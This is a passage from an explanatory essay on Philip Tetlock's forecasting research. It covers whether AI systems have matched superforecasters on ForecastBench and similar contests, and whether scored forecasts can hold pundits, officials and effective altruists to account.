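In the late 2010s Tetlock helped IARPA recruit people for its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which compared the forecasts of people, algorithms and combinations of the two. He told Wiblin in 2019 that it had been very difficult for algorithms to make progress on the agency's questions.

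Tetlock attributed this to a shortage of data. For economic statistics in rich countries, a model can learn from long records how each series moves and how far one lags behind another. There is no such record for the Syrian civil war or for negotiations with North Korea, so base rates are elusive and a model has little to start from. Tetlock thought that bank loan officers should worry about their jobs and that geopolitical analysts probably had longer. On stage with Labenz, he asked himself whether that would always be so and answered, "I don't like to say 'always.' I suspect not."

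IARPA used the computer game Civilization V for a tournament on what would have happened if history had gone differently, and it barred machine learning. The game can generate unlimited data, and Tetlock said the agency knew that a program could play it millions of times and become its champion.

He took much the same view in March 2020, when he told Cowen that combining people with machines was "trench warfare". But he never treated human judgement as special. He reminded Cowen that simple statistical rules had repeatedly outperformed people since the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the two in the 1950s. In a small COVID-19 tournament Tetlock was running at the time, plain extrapolation was proving hard to beat. He had also told Wiblin that it would be a mistake to think of superforecasters as entirely human, because they used statistical aids and some ran their own simulations.

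The argument about missing data was reasonable for systems that learned from tables of past cases. But language models learn from text and can search the news, so they can look for precedents for a war or a negotiation much as a superforecaster does. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models still couldn't compete with the best people on political questions. A year later he had changed his mind, as he explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He argues that people often fall back on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

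Tetlock's view had also changed. According to Harvard Kennedy School, he said on the June 2026 panel that it was strange to spend so much time improving human judgement when AI "may soon be very close to, or beyond, the best humans".

### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

Tetlock advises ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Ezra Karger leads the project at the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions concern events that have not happened yet, so no model can have memorised the answers. According to the research group Epoch AI, the questions come in two types. Software generates "dataset" questions from sources such as stock prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. "Market" questions come from prediction sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The two types count equally towards the overall score. When the project began, *A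 Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reported that expert forecasters beat the best language model.

The institute now converts Brier scores to a scale on which always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. In October 2026 the economist Tim Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gave these scores:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
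| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| Language models without special tuning | just over 61 |

Harford explains that a forecaster would score 68.9 by assigning a 68.9% probability to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't. That forecaster's Brier score would be 0.311², or about 0.097. The 0.1-point gap between the superforecasters and the best AI equals only about 0.0006 on the Brier scale.

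In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had ranked a system from the company Cassi AI first among the AI entries. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, has several models make forecasts, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The overall difference between the system and the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), though this doesn't prove that they are equal. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had extrapolated a central estimate of November 2026 for parity, about four months later than this result.

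The evidence on human forecasters in this comparison is weak. The superforecasters last took part in 2024 and answered none of the newest models' questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom revised their forecasts. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project, sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but his findings on teamwork and frequent small revisions support the objection.

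The company also suspects that the models copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis from August 2026, found that no forecaster on ForecastBench had beaten the market prices after correcting for the 527 tests involved. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. That weakens the claim that AI has matched human insight into one-off events, but it also means the superforecasters had no proven advantage over the market on these questions.

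Metaculus runs a contest that collects new forecasts from professional forecasters and bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer lead is easily explained by chance, though professionals still took the top four individual places.

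*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Guo, 2026) tested four leading models' forecasts of all 104 matches. None beat the betting market's Brier score, and all four picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches. Models that agree this often may be relying on much the same evidence. If so, pooling their forecasts would add little, and extremizing the pooled forecast would be risky.

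Tetlock's "very close to" is therefore already true for questions that resolve within months, but the head-to-head tests haven't yet established "beyond". Parity on such questions is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes, because Brier scores barely change when a forecaster misjudges a very small probability.

AI systems are weaker at conditional forecasts, such as how likely a market crash is if a given party wins an election. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these, and the experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 still placed them below top superforecasters. Bayesian question clusters depend on this skill because every likelihood ratio combines two conditional forecasts. The institute is measuring progress with Freeciv, a clone of Civilization in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one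 thing and see what follows.

### What is left for human forecasters?

On the Harvard panel, Karger answered that the field should concentrate on being useful. He said researchers often start with the academic literature when they should start with questions policymakers care about and ask how forecasting can help.

This is good advice about what to forecast, but it doesn't explain why a person should do the forecasting. An official could put the same questions to an AI, and de Neufville expects many will. He argues that a single probability is of little use to someone choosing between policies, who also needs to know what would make the outcome more or less likely. Bringing people together to work through every alternative is often too slow and expensive, but an AI can work through them cheaply.

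Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official on the panel, was more concerned with who makes the decision, and wanted predictions to inform a person who would then exercise judgement and take responsibility. Harford thinks that people also gain from making forecasts themselves, just as a student learns from drafting an essay. He cites work by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised. Officials who only read an AI's forecast would miss that benefit, even if the forecast was accurate.

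## Can scored forecasts hold pundits, officials and effective altruists to account?

Tetlock hoped that scoring forecasts in tournaments would improve public debate as well as identify good forecasters. In *How to Win at Forecasting*, his 2012 conversation with Edge, he said he had been asking for nearly thirty years why public debate is so poor and why it often gets worse as the stakes rise. In a passage reprinted by Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, he argued that pundits will speak more carefully if they know someone is measuring their accuracy, and that this will improve debate.

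### How do pundits avoid being wrong?

Neither American conservatives nor liberals foresaw the Soviet collapse, and neither group suffered for missing it. Conservatives said afterwards that Reagan had won the Cold War, and liberals said that the Soviet economy would have collapsed even without him.

In the 2015 master class, Tetlock put much of the blame on pundits' motives. They want to be accurate, but they also want to defend their past positions, claim credit and show loyalty to their own side. His extreme case was Dick Morris, a commentator who predicted on Fox News that Mitt Romney would surge. By Tetlock's account, Morris later admitted that he had known the campaign was failing and had wanted to encourage his own side. Most pundits are less calculating and couldn't say how much of a forecast is sincere. Tetlock suggested that they could test themselves by entering a forecasting tournament.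 If their probabilities change when they enter, they weren't aiming only at accuracy before.

Vague language protects them too. On the June 2026 panel at Harvard Kennedy School, Tetlock said that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. A pundit who uses the phrase can claim to have meant 80% if the event happens and 20% if it doesn't. Either way, the Brier penalty would be only 0.04, compared with 0.25 for someone who says 50% every time.

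Audiences let this pass because they replace the hard question of whether their own side knows the answer with the easier one of whether they trust their side more than the other. The advertising executive Rory Sutherland pointed out in the class that broadcasters make things worse because they don't like to invite back guests who qualify everything.

Someone who gives a precise answer may please nobody. Tetlock asked Wiblin to imagine a person who has read the reports of the UN's climate panel and is 72% confident that its temperature projections for 2100 are right to within 0.3°C. Tetlock split the remaining 28% evenly between the panel having overestimated the warming and having underestimated it. Is this person a believer or a denier? In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he said that many people think forecasting tournaments cause "analysis paralysis" among activists for this reason.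 But the 14% chance that the panel has underestimated the warming is a reason to do more.

### Why would a famous expert enter a tournament?

Tetlock's remedy is a contest in which only accuracy earns points. To enter, a pundit who thinks the eurozone is doomed must answer a question like "Will Greece formally leave by May 2013?" This loses part of the original claim, since the eurozone could survive until June 2013 and still be doomed. Tetlock therefore wants many such questions, asked repeatedly.

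Tetlock told Conversations with Tyler that he had invited "lots of big shots" to take part in forecasting tournaments from the beginning and that they repeatedly turned him down. He mentioned a 1980s correspondence about tournaments with William Safire, the *New York Times* columnist, and concluded that ambitious young people see a tournament as a chance to rise, while established people see a risk of losing their standing. He asked the host, Tyler Cowen, to imagine a 65-year-old intelligence analyst who is the president's main adviser on China. If a research agency proposed to score the analyst against 25-year-olds on what Xi Jinping will do next, Tetlock said, he would probably try to stop the project.

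A famous expert has little to gain from a forecasting tournament, because winning only preserves the reputation he already has and losing may damage it. Even anonymity doesn't help much. Tetlock told the master class that fewer than 10% of the people his co-author Dan Gardner surveyed were willing to compete anonymously. He called it "a minor miracle" that the IARPA tournament took place, because government agencies aren't supposed to pay for exercises that could embarrass them.

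Participants in the master class looked for a way around this. The activist Wael Ghonim suggested publishing only the forecasts that pundits got right. That might attract them, but it would remove the accountability. If a hundred pundits guessed at random on ten yes-or-no questions, almost all would have at least one success to advertise. The inventor Dean Kamen preferred a public contest with a prize of perhaps $10 million, which would make it obvious if famous pundits stayed away. Kahneman doubted that dispassionate forecasters could improve public thinking while politically motivated people "shout a lot louder". Tetlock replied that his minimum goal was to make it slightly more embarrassing to be incorrigibly closed-minded.

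### Does accountability make people more evasive?

Cowen asked whether scoring pundits might backfire, since Tetlock's own early research suggested that holding people accountable can lead them to become evasive and deceive themselves.

Tetlock answered that it depends on the kind of accountability. An employee who has to justify decisions to a boss benefits from learning the boss's view and moving towards it, or from putting off the decision. A tournament rewards only accuracy, so a forecaster who shades a probability to please an ally can expect a worse score.

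This is a convincing account of what happens inside a tournament. But Cowen pressed him about pundits on the evening news, whose records aren't shown on screen. If a score made them look bad, Cowen suggested, they might retreat even further from claims that anyone can check. Tetlock joked that he didn't know if they could run much further away than they already had. That doesn't answer the objection, because his reply covers only the people who agree to be scored, and he had just explained why the most influential ones don't.

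In the master class, Tetlock said he would advise intelligence agencies to favour job applicants who do well in tournaments. When Ghonim asked whether superforecasters would become less accurate once they worked there, Tetlock thought they would to some degree, because they would have to get along with their boss and colleagues. An agency that wants accurate forecasts therefore has to keep scoring its forecasters after it hires them, and keep office politics out of the scores.

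Cowen also pointed out that choosing which questions to ask is a matter of values. Tetlock agreed that partisans who wrote the questions could skew the results even if the scoring were perfectly objective. His remedy in the master class was to let each side of a dispute nominate questions.

### Did Brexit campaigners misread him?

People can also use forecasting scores to attack experts in a political debate. During the 2016 campaign over Britain's membership of the European Union, Michael Gove, a minister who wanted to leave, said that the country had had enough of experts. He and Dominic Cummings, later an adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, both cited Tetlock's work. In his first interview with 80,000 Hours, Tetlock said that using *Expert Political Judgment* as a reason to ignore experts on Brexit was "a somewhat dangerous misreading". He didn't promise that the experts would be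 right, but he thought it dangerous to ignore them completely. He wrote a new preface largely about the balance between scepticism and "know-nothingism".

Gove's argument had some basis in the book. Tetlock told Cowen that experts' forecasts of the consequences of Brexit were probably not much more accurate than simple extrapolation. But extrapolation doesn't favour leaving either, because in 2016 it would have extended the trend of a country inside the EU, which isn't direct evidence of what would happen outside. The campaigners also made predictions, and Tetlock's research gives no reason to hold politicians to an easier test than economists.

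### Can anyone score a claim about the past?

Arguments about Brexit or Reagan depend on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Anyone who calls a president good or bad is comparing the actual world with one that nobody can observe. Tetlock told Wiblin that this is like running a medical trial with made-up data for the control group, which makes every treatment appear to work.

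Tetlock had evidence of how people fill in the missing data. In the early 1990s he asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still exist if Reagan had never been president. He told the master class that their answers correlated so closely with their politics that the question could have been an item on a scale of ideology. Liberals and conservatives agreed on how easily history could have changed, since both accepted that Reagan nearly died when a gunman shot him in 1981. They disagreed about what would have followed if he had died.

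Tetlock says superforecasters handle such questions differently. He uses the economist Albert Hirschman's term "self-subversion" for being willing to consider counterfactuals that hurt one's own side. A liberal might admit that the Soviet Union could have survived without Reagan, and a conservative might admit that it could have collapsed anyway. Considering these possibilities makes forecasters more aware of how uncertain their causal beliefs are, and so less likely to be overconfident about the future.

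IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* describes a programme that began because hardly anyone had measured which methods produce accurate counterfactuals, even though agencies draw lessons from them after every failure. To find out whether people could get better at counterfactuals, IARPA needed a world in which someone could know the answers, so it held a tournament using the game Civilization V, in which Tetlock's team competed.

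The forecasters read a "world report" describing how a game between computer-controlled civilisations had unfolded. They then estimated what would have happened if something had been different at, say, turn 100. The organisers could check these estimates by rerunning the game with that change. The teams couldn't rerun it themselves, which put them in the position of analysts studying a real war. Tetlock thought the game resembled history in that many causes interact, some moves are hard to reverse, and chance plays a part.

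Tetlock told 80,000 Hours in 2019 about an early finding that surprised him. Some people who knew the game very well made poor forecasts, while others who knew little about it but used simple statistical rules did reasonably well. Wiblin suggested that good players have trained intuitions about the best move but not about moves they would never consider, which are often the subject of counterfactual questions.

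The published results of FOCUS give little detail. In its closing summary, IARPA concluded that the programme had improved analysts' ability to learn from the past and mentioned tests on hundreds of people, but gave no accuracy figures. Quartz reported that a team of superforecasters did well in the programme, which also included a simulated pandemic. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (2021), which covered a similar task for small teams, found that averaging members' first and revised estimates together produced more accurate forecasts than averaging only the revised ones. This is odd, because people should improve after hearing their teammates' arguments. The proposed explanation was that members had already done most of their analysis before the first estimate.

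None of this shows that skill in a game carries over to real history, an assumption Tetlock called a "leap of faith". He proposed testing beliefs about the past indirectly, through the forecasts that tend to go with them. Nobody can rerun the 2004 expansion of NATO into the Baltic states, but someone who thinks Russia would have been just as hostile without it will probably also make certain forecasts about sanctions and arms sales to Ukraine. If those forecasts fail, the belief about 2004 becomes less plausible. The method works only when rival views of the past imply different forecasts, and two people who disagree completely about NATO could still expect the same thing from Russia next year.

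*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) provides some evidence on transfer, though only for AI models. It tested how well they forecast games of Freeciv, the Civilization clone. Across 30 models, those that forecast the game well also tended to do well on real-world questions, with a rank correlation of 0.43. But game scores correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.48, with a general index of AI capability. Better models may be better at both tasks, in which case practising on the game wouldn't necessarily improve real-world forecasts. The paper also includes what-if tests, such as switching a civilisation's government to a republic, but Lee and colleagues present these as demonstrations. They also caution that the game's rule-following opponents don't adapt as human adversaries would.

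### Would better forecasts prevent wars?

Tetlock expects the largest benefits where leaders misjudge each other. He told Wiblin in 2019 that if the leaders of every country consulted competently run tournaments, gross miscalculations in trade and nuclear negotiations would be less likely. He said leaders would also see more clearly why they need limits on cyber and biological weapons and systems to prevent accidental war. "I'm not utopian about it", he added, since their interests would still conflict.

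Two years earlier, Tetlock's first interview with Wiblin covered whether more accurate forecasting could make the world more dangerous. It could if it encouraged leaders to take risks they had avoided because of uncertainty.

Suppose a leader can threaten a rival in a series of crises. The leader gains 1 unit if the rival backs down and loses 20 if the threat leads to war, so the threat is worth making whenever the chance of war is below about 4.8%. A leader who can only estimate the chance at 10% in every crisis never makes the threat, and no war results. Now suppose a tournament lets the leader tell apart the half of crises where the chance is 2% and the half where it is 18%. The leader makes the threat in the 2% cases, and war follows in 1% of all crises.

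Better forecasts can also prevent wars. If the vague estimate had been 4%, the leader would have made the threat every time and caused a war in 4% of crises. If a tournament separated these crises into equal groups with risks of 1% and 7%, the leader would make the threat only in the 1% group, and war would follow in 0.5% of all crises. Whether accuracy prevents wars therefore depends partly on whether leaders are now too reckless or too cautious. Tetlock's optimism is most plausible for wars that nobody wants, where a leader who saw the danger would step back.

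### What did he tell effective altruists?

Effective altruists are an unusually receptive audience for Tetlock. Wiblin called his work essential to good judgement, and Open Philanthropy, then the largest donor to 80,000 Hours, paid for a calibration training tool on its website. But Tetlock was more cautious than his hosts about how they could use his findings.

In 80,000 Hours' *Interview with Prof Tetlock on epistemic modesty, predicting catastrophic risks, AI* (2017), Wiblin asked about a debate among effective altruists over whether people should give their own opinion no more weight than anyone else's. Tetlock replied, "I've never been able to impose that kind of monastic discipline on myself". He said the line between the inside view, which starts from the details of a case, and the outside view, which starts from similar cases, is blurry. For example, a forecaster might begin with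 a 35% base rate of divorce and then adjust it after hearing that a couple has been quarrelling.

That is a good account of how to use a base rate, but Wiblin had also asked about deferring to other people. Tetlock made his forecasts worse when he tried to correct his project's pooled forecast, which supports more deference than his answer did. But a pool still needs people who think for themselves, because members who only copy it add nothing. A sensible compromise is to contribute one's own estimate to the pool and then act on the pooled figure.

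Tetlock's advice to practise on closely related questions extended to philanthropy, where he recommended training on projects very like the ones people might fund.

At the 2019 conference, Labenz asked whether someone deciding how involved to get in a problem such as the next US election should consult superforecasters. The superforecasters could estimate, for example, the chance of war with Iran if Trump won and if he lost. Tetlock thought this was possible in principle, but said superforecasting wasn't "ready for prime-time applications" of this kind. It would need a dedicated group of good forecasters with a range of political views, and he didn't think one existed.

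As another reason for caution, he mentioned the sociologist Duncan Watts's finding that most events people considered important at the time had faded from memory by later generations. The discovery of DNA, the atomic bomb and Hitler were exceptions. If people usually overestimate the importance of their own moment, a movement that tries to find the most important problems should expect to make the same mistake.

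Tetlock also asked his audience, "How utilitarian are you, really?" In a 2000 paper, he had argued that every ideological group refuses to consider certain trade-offs. A movement that follows cost-benefit reasoning wherever it leads would be an exception, so he looked for the audience's taboos. He asked whether fetal rights would be unacceptable as a cause, and an audience member said no. He suggested that support for Trump might be taboo, but Labenz said he had heard sincere support for him at these conferences. Tetlock concluded that the group "pushes open-mindedness to a degree that I have not seen in many organizations".

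This assessment is generous, given that it rests on a few replies from the audience. Someone can be willing to discuss a cause without seriously considering funding it. The open-mindedness that Tetlock found in good forecasters was a willingness to treat their own beliefs as testable, which is harder than tolerating an unusual topic. A stronger test would be how often the movement changes its priorities when the evidence goes against them.

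### Rewarding good questions

Accurate answers are of little use if nobody needs them. Tetlock told the conference that the next generation of tournaments should "focus on the quality of questions as much as the accuracy of the answers". Each side of a policy dispute would propose questions whose answers it expected to favour its view. Pundits could also help by suggesting questions. Tetlock thought the columnist Thomas Friedman was an insightful source of them, though he had no evidence that Friedman was a good forecaster.

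Good questions are difficult to write because they have to be narrow enough to score and still bear on a large issue. Tetlock's question clusters try to do both. Good questions are also difficult to reward. Tetlock acknowledged in *A Short Course in Superforecasting* that researchers know much more about measuring accuracy than about measuring the quality of questions. He judged that tournaments were still at least two-thirds short of the ideal discussed in the master class, a mechanism that could guide policy precisely.

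A forecasting question is better if its answer could change what someone does. Suppose a foundation will fund a project if its chance of success is above 10%. If the foundation's estimate is 30% and the true figure is 25%, correcting the error improves the expected Brier score by 0.0025, but the foundation funds the project anyway. If its estimate is 12% and the true figure is 8%, the correction improves the score by only 0.0016 but reverses the decision. A tournament that rewards only accuracy would give more credit for the first correction.

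Good forecasters won't necessarily make that decision well, either. A superforecaster in FOCUS told Quartz, "Our skills don't guarantee that we'll be good decision makers", though she thought lacking those skills was a serious weakness. Kahneman had said in the master class that the problem lay with the client and whether decision-makers were ready to use the forecasts.

On the 2026 Harvard panel, Kayyem said she judges disaster management by the harm avoided, such as whether 4,000 people die instead of 100,000. The same standard could apply to forecasts, but crediting a forecast with saving those lives would require knowing what officials would have done without it. Tetlock told Labenz that a control group removes the need for counterfactuals. Instead of simulating a world without the forecast, researchers could give forecasts to some randomly chosen officials or grant-makers, withhold them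 from others and compare what each group decided.
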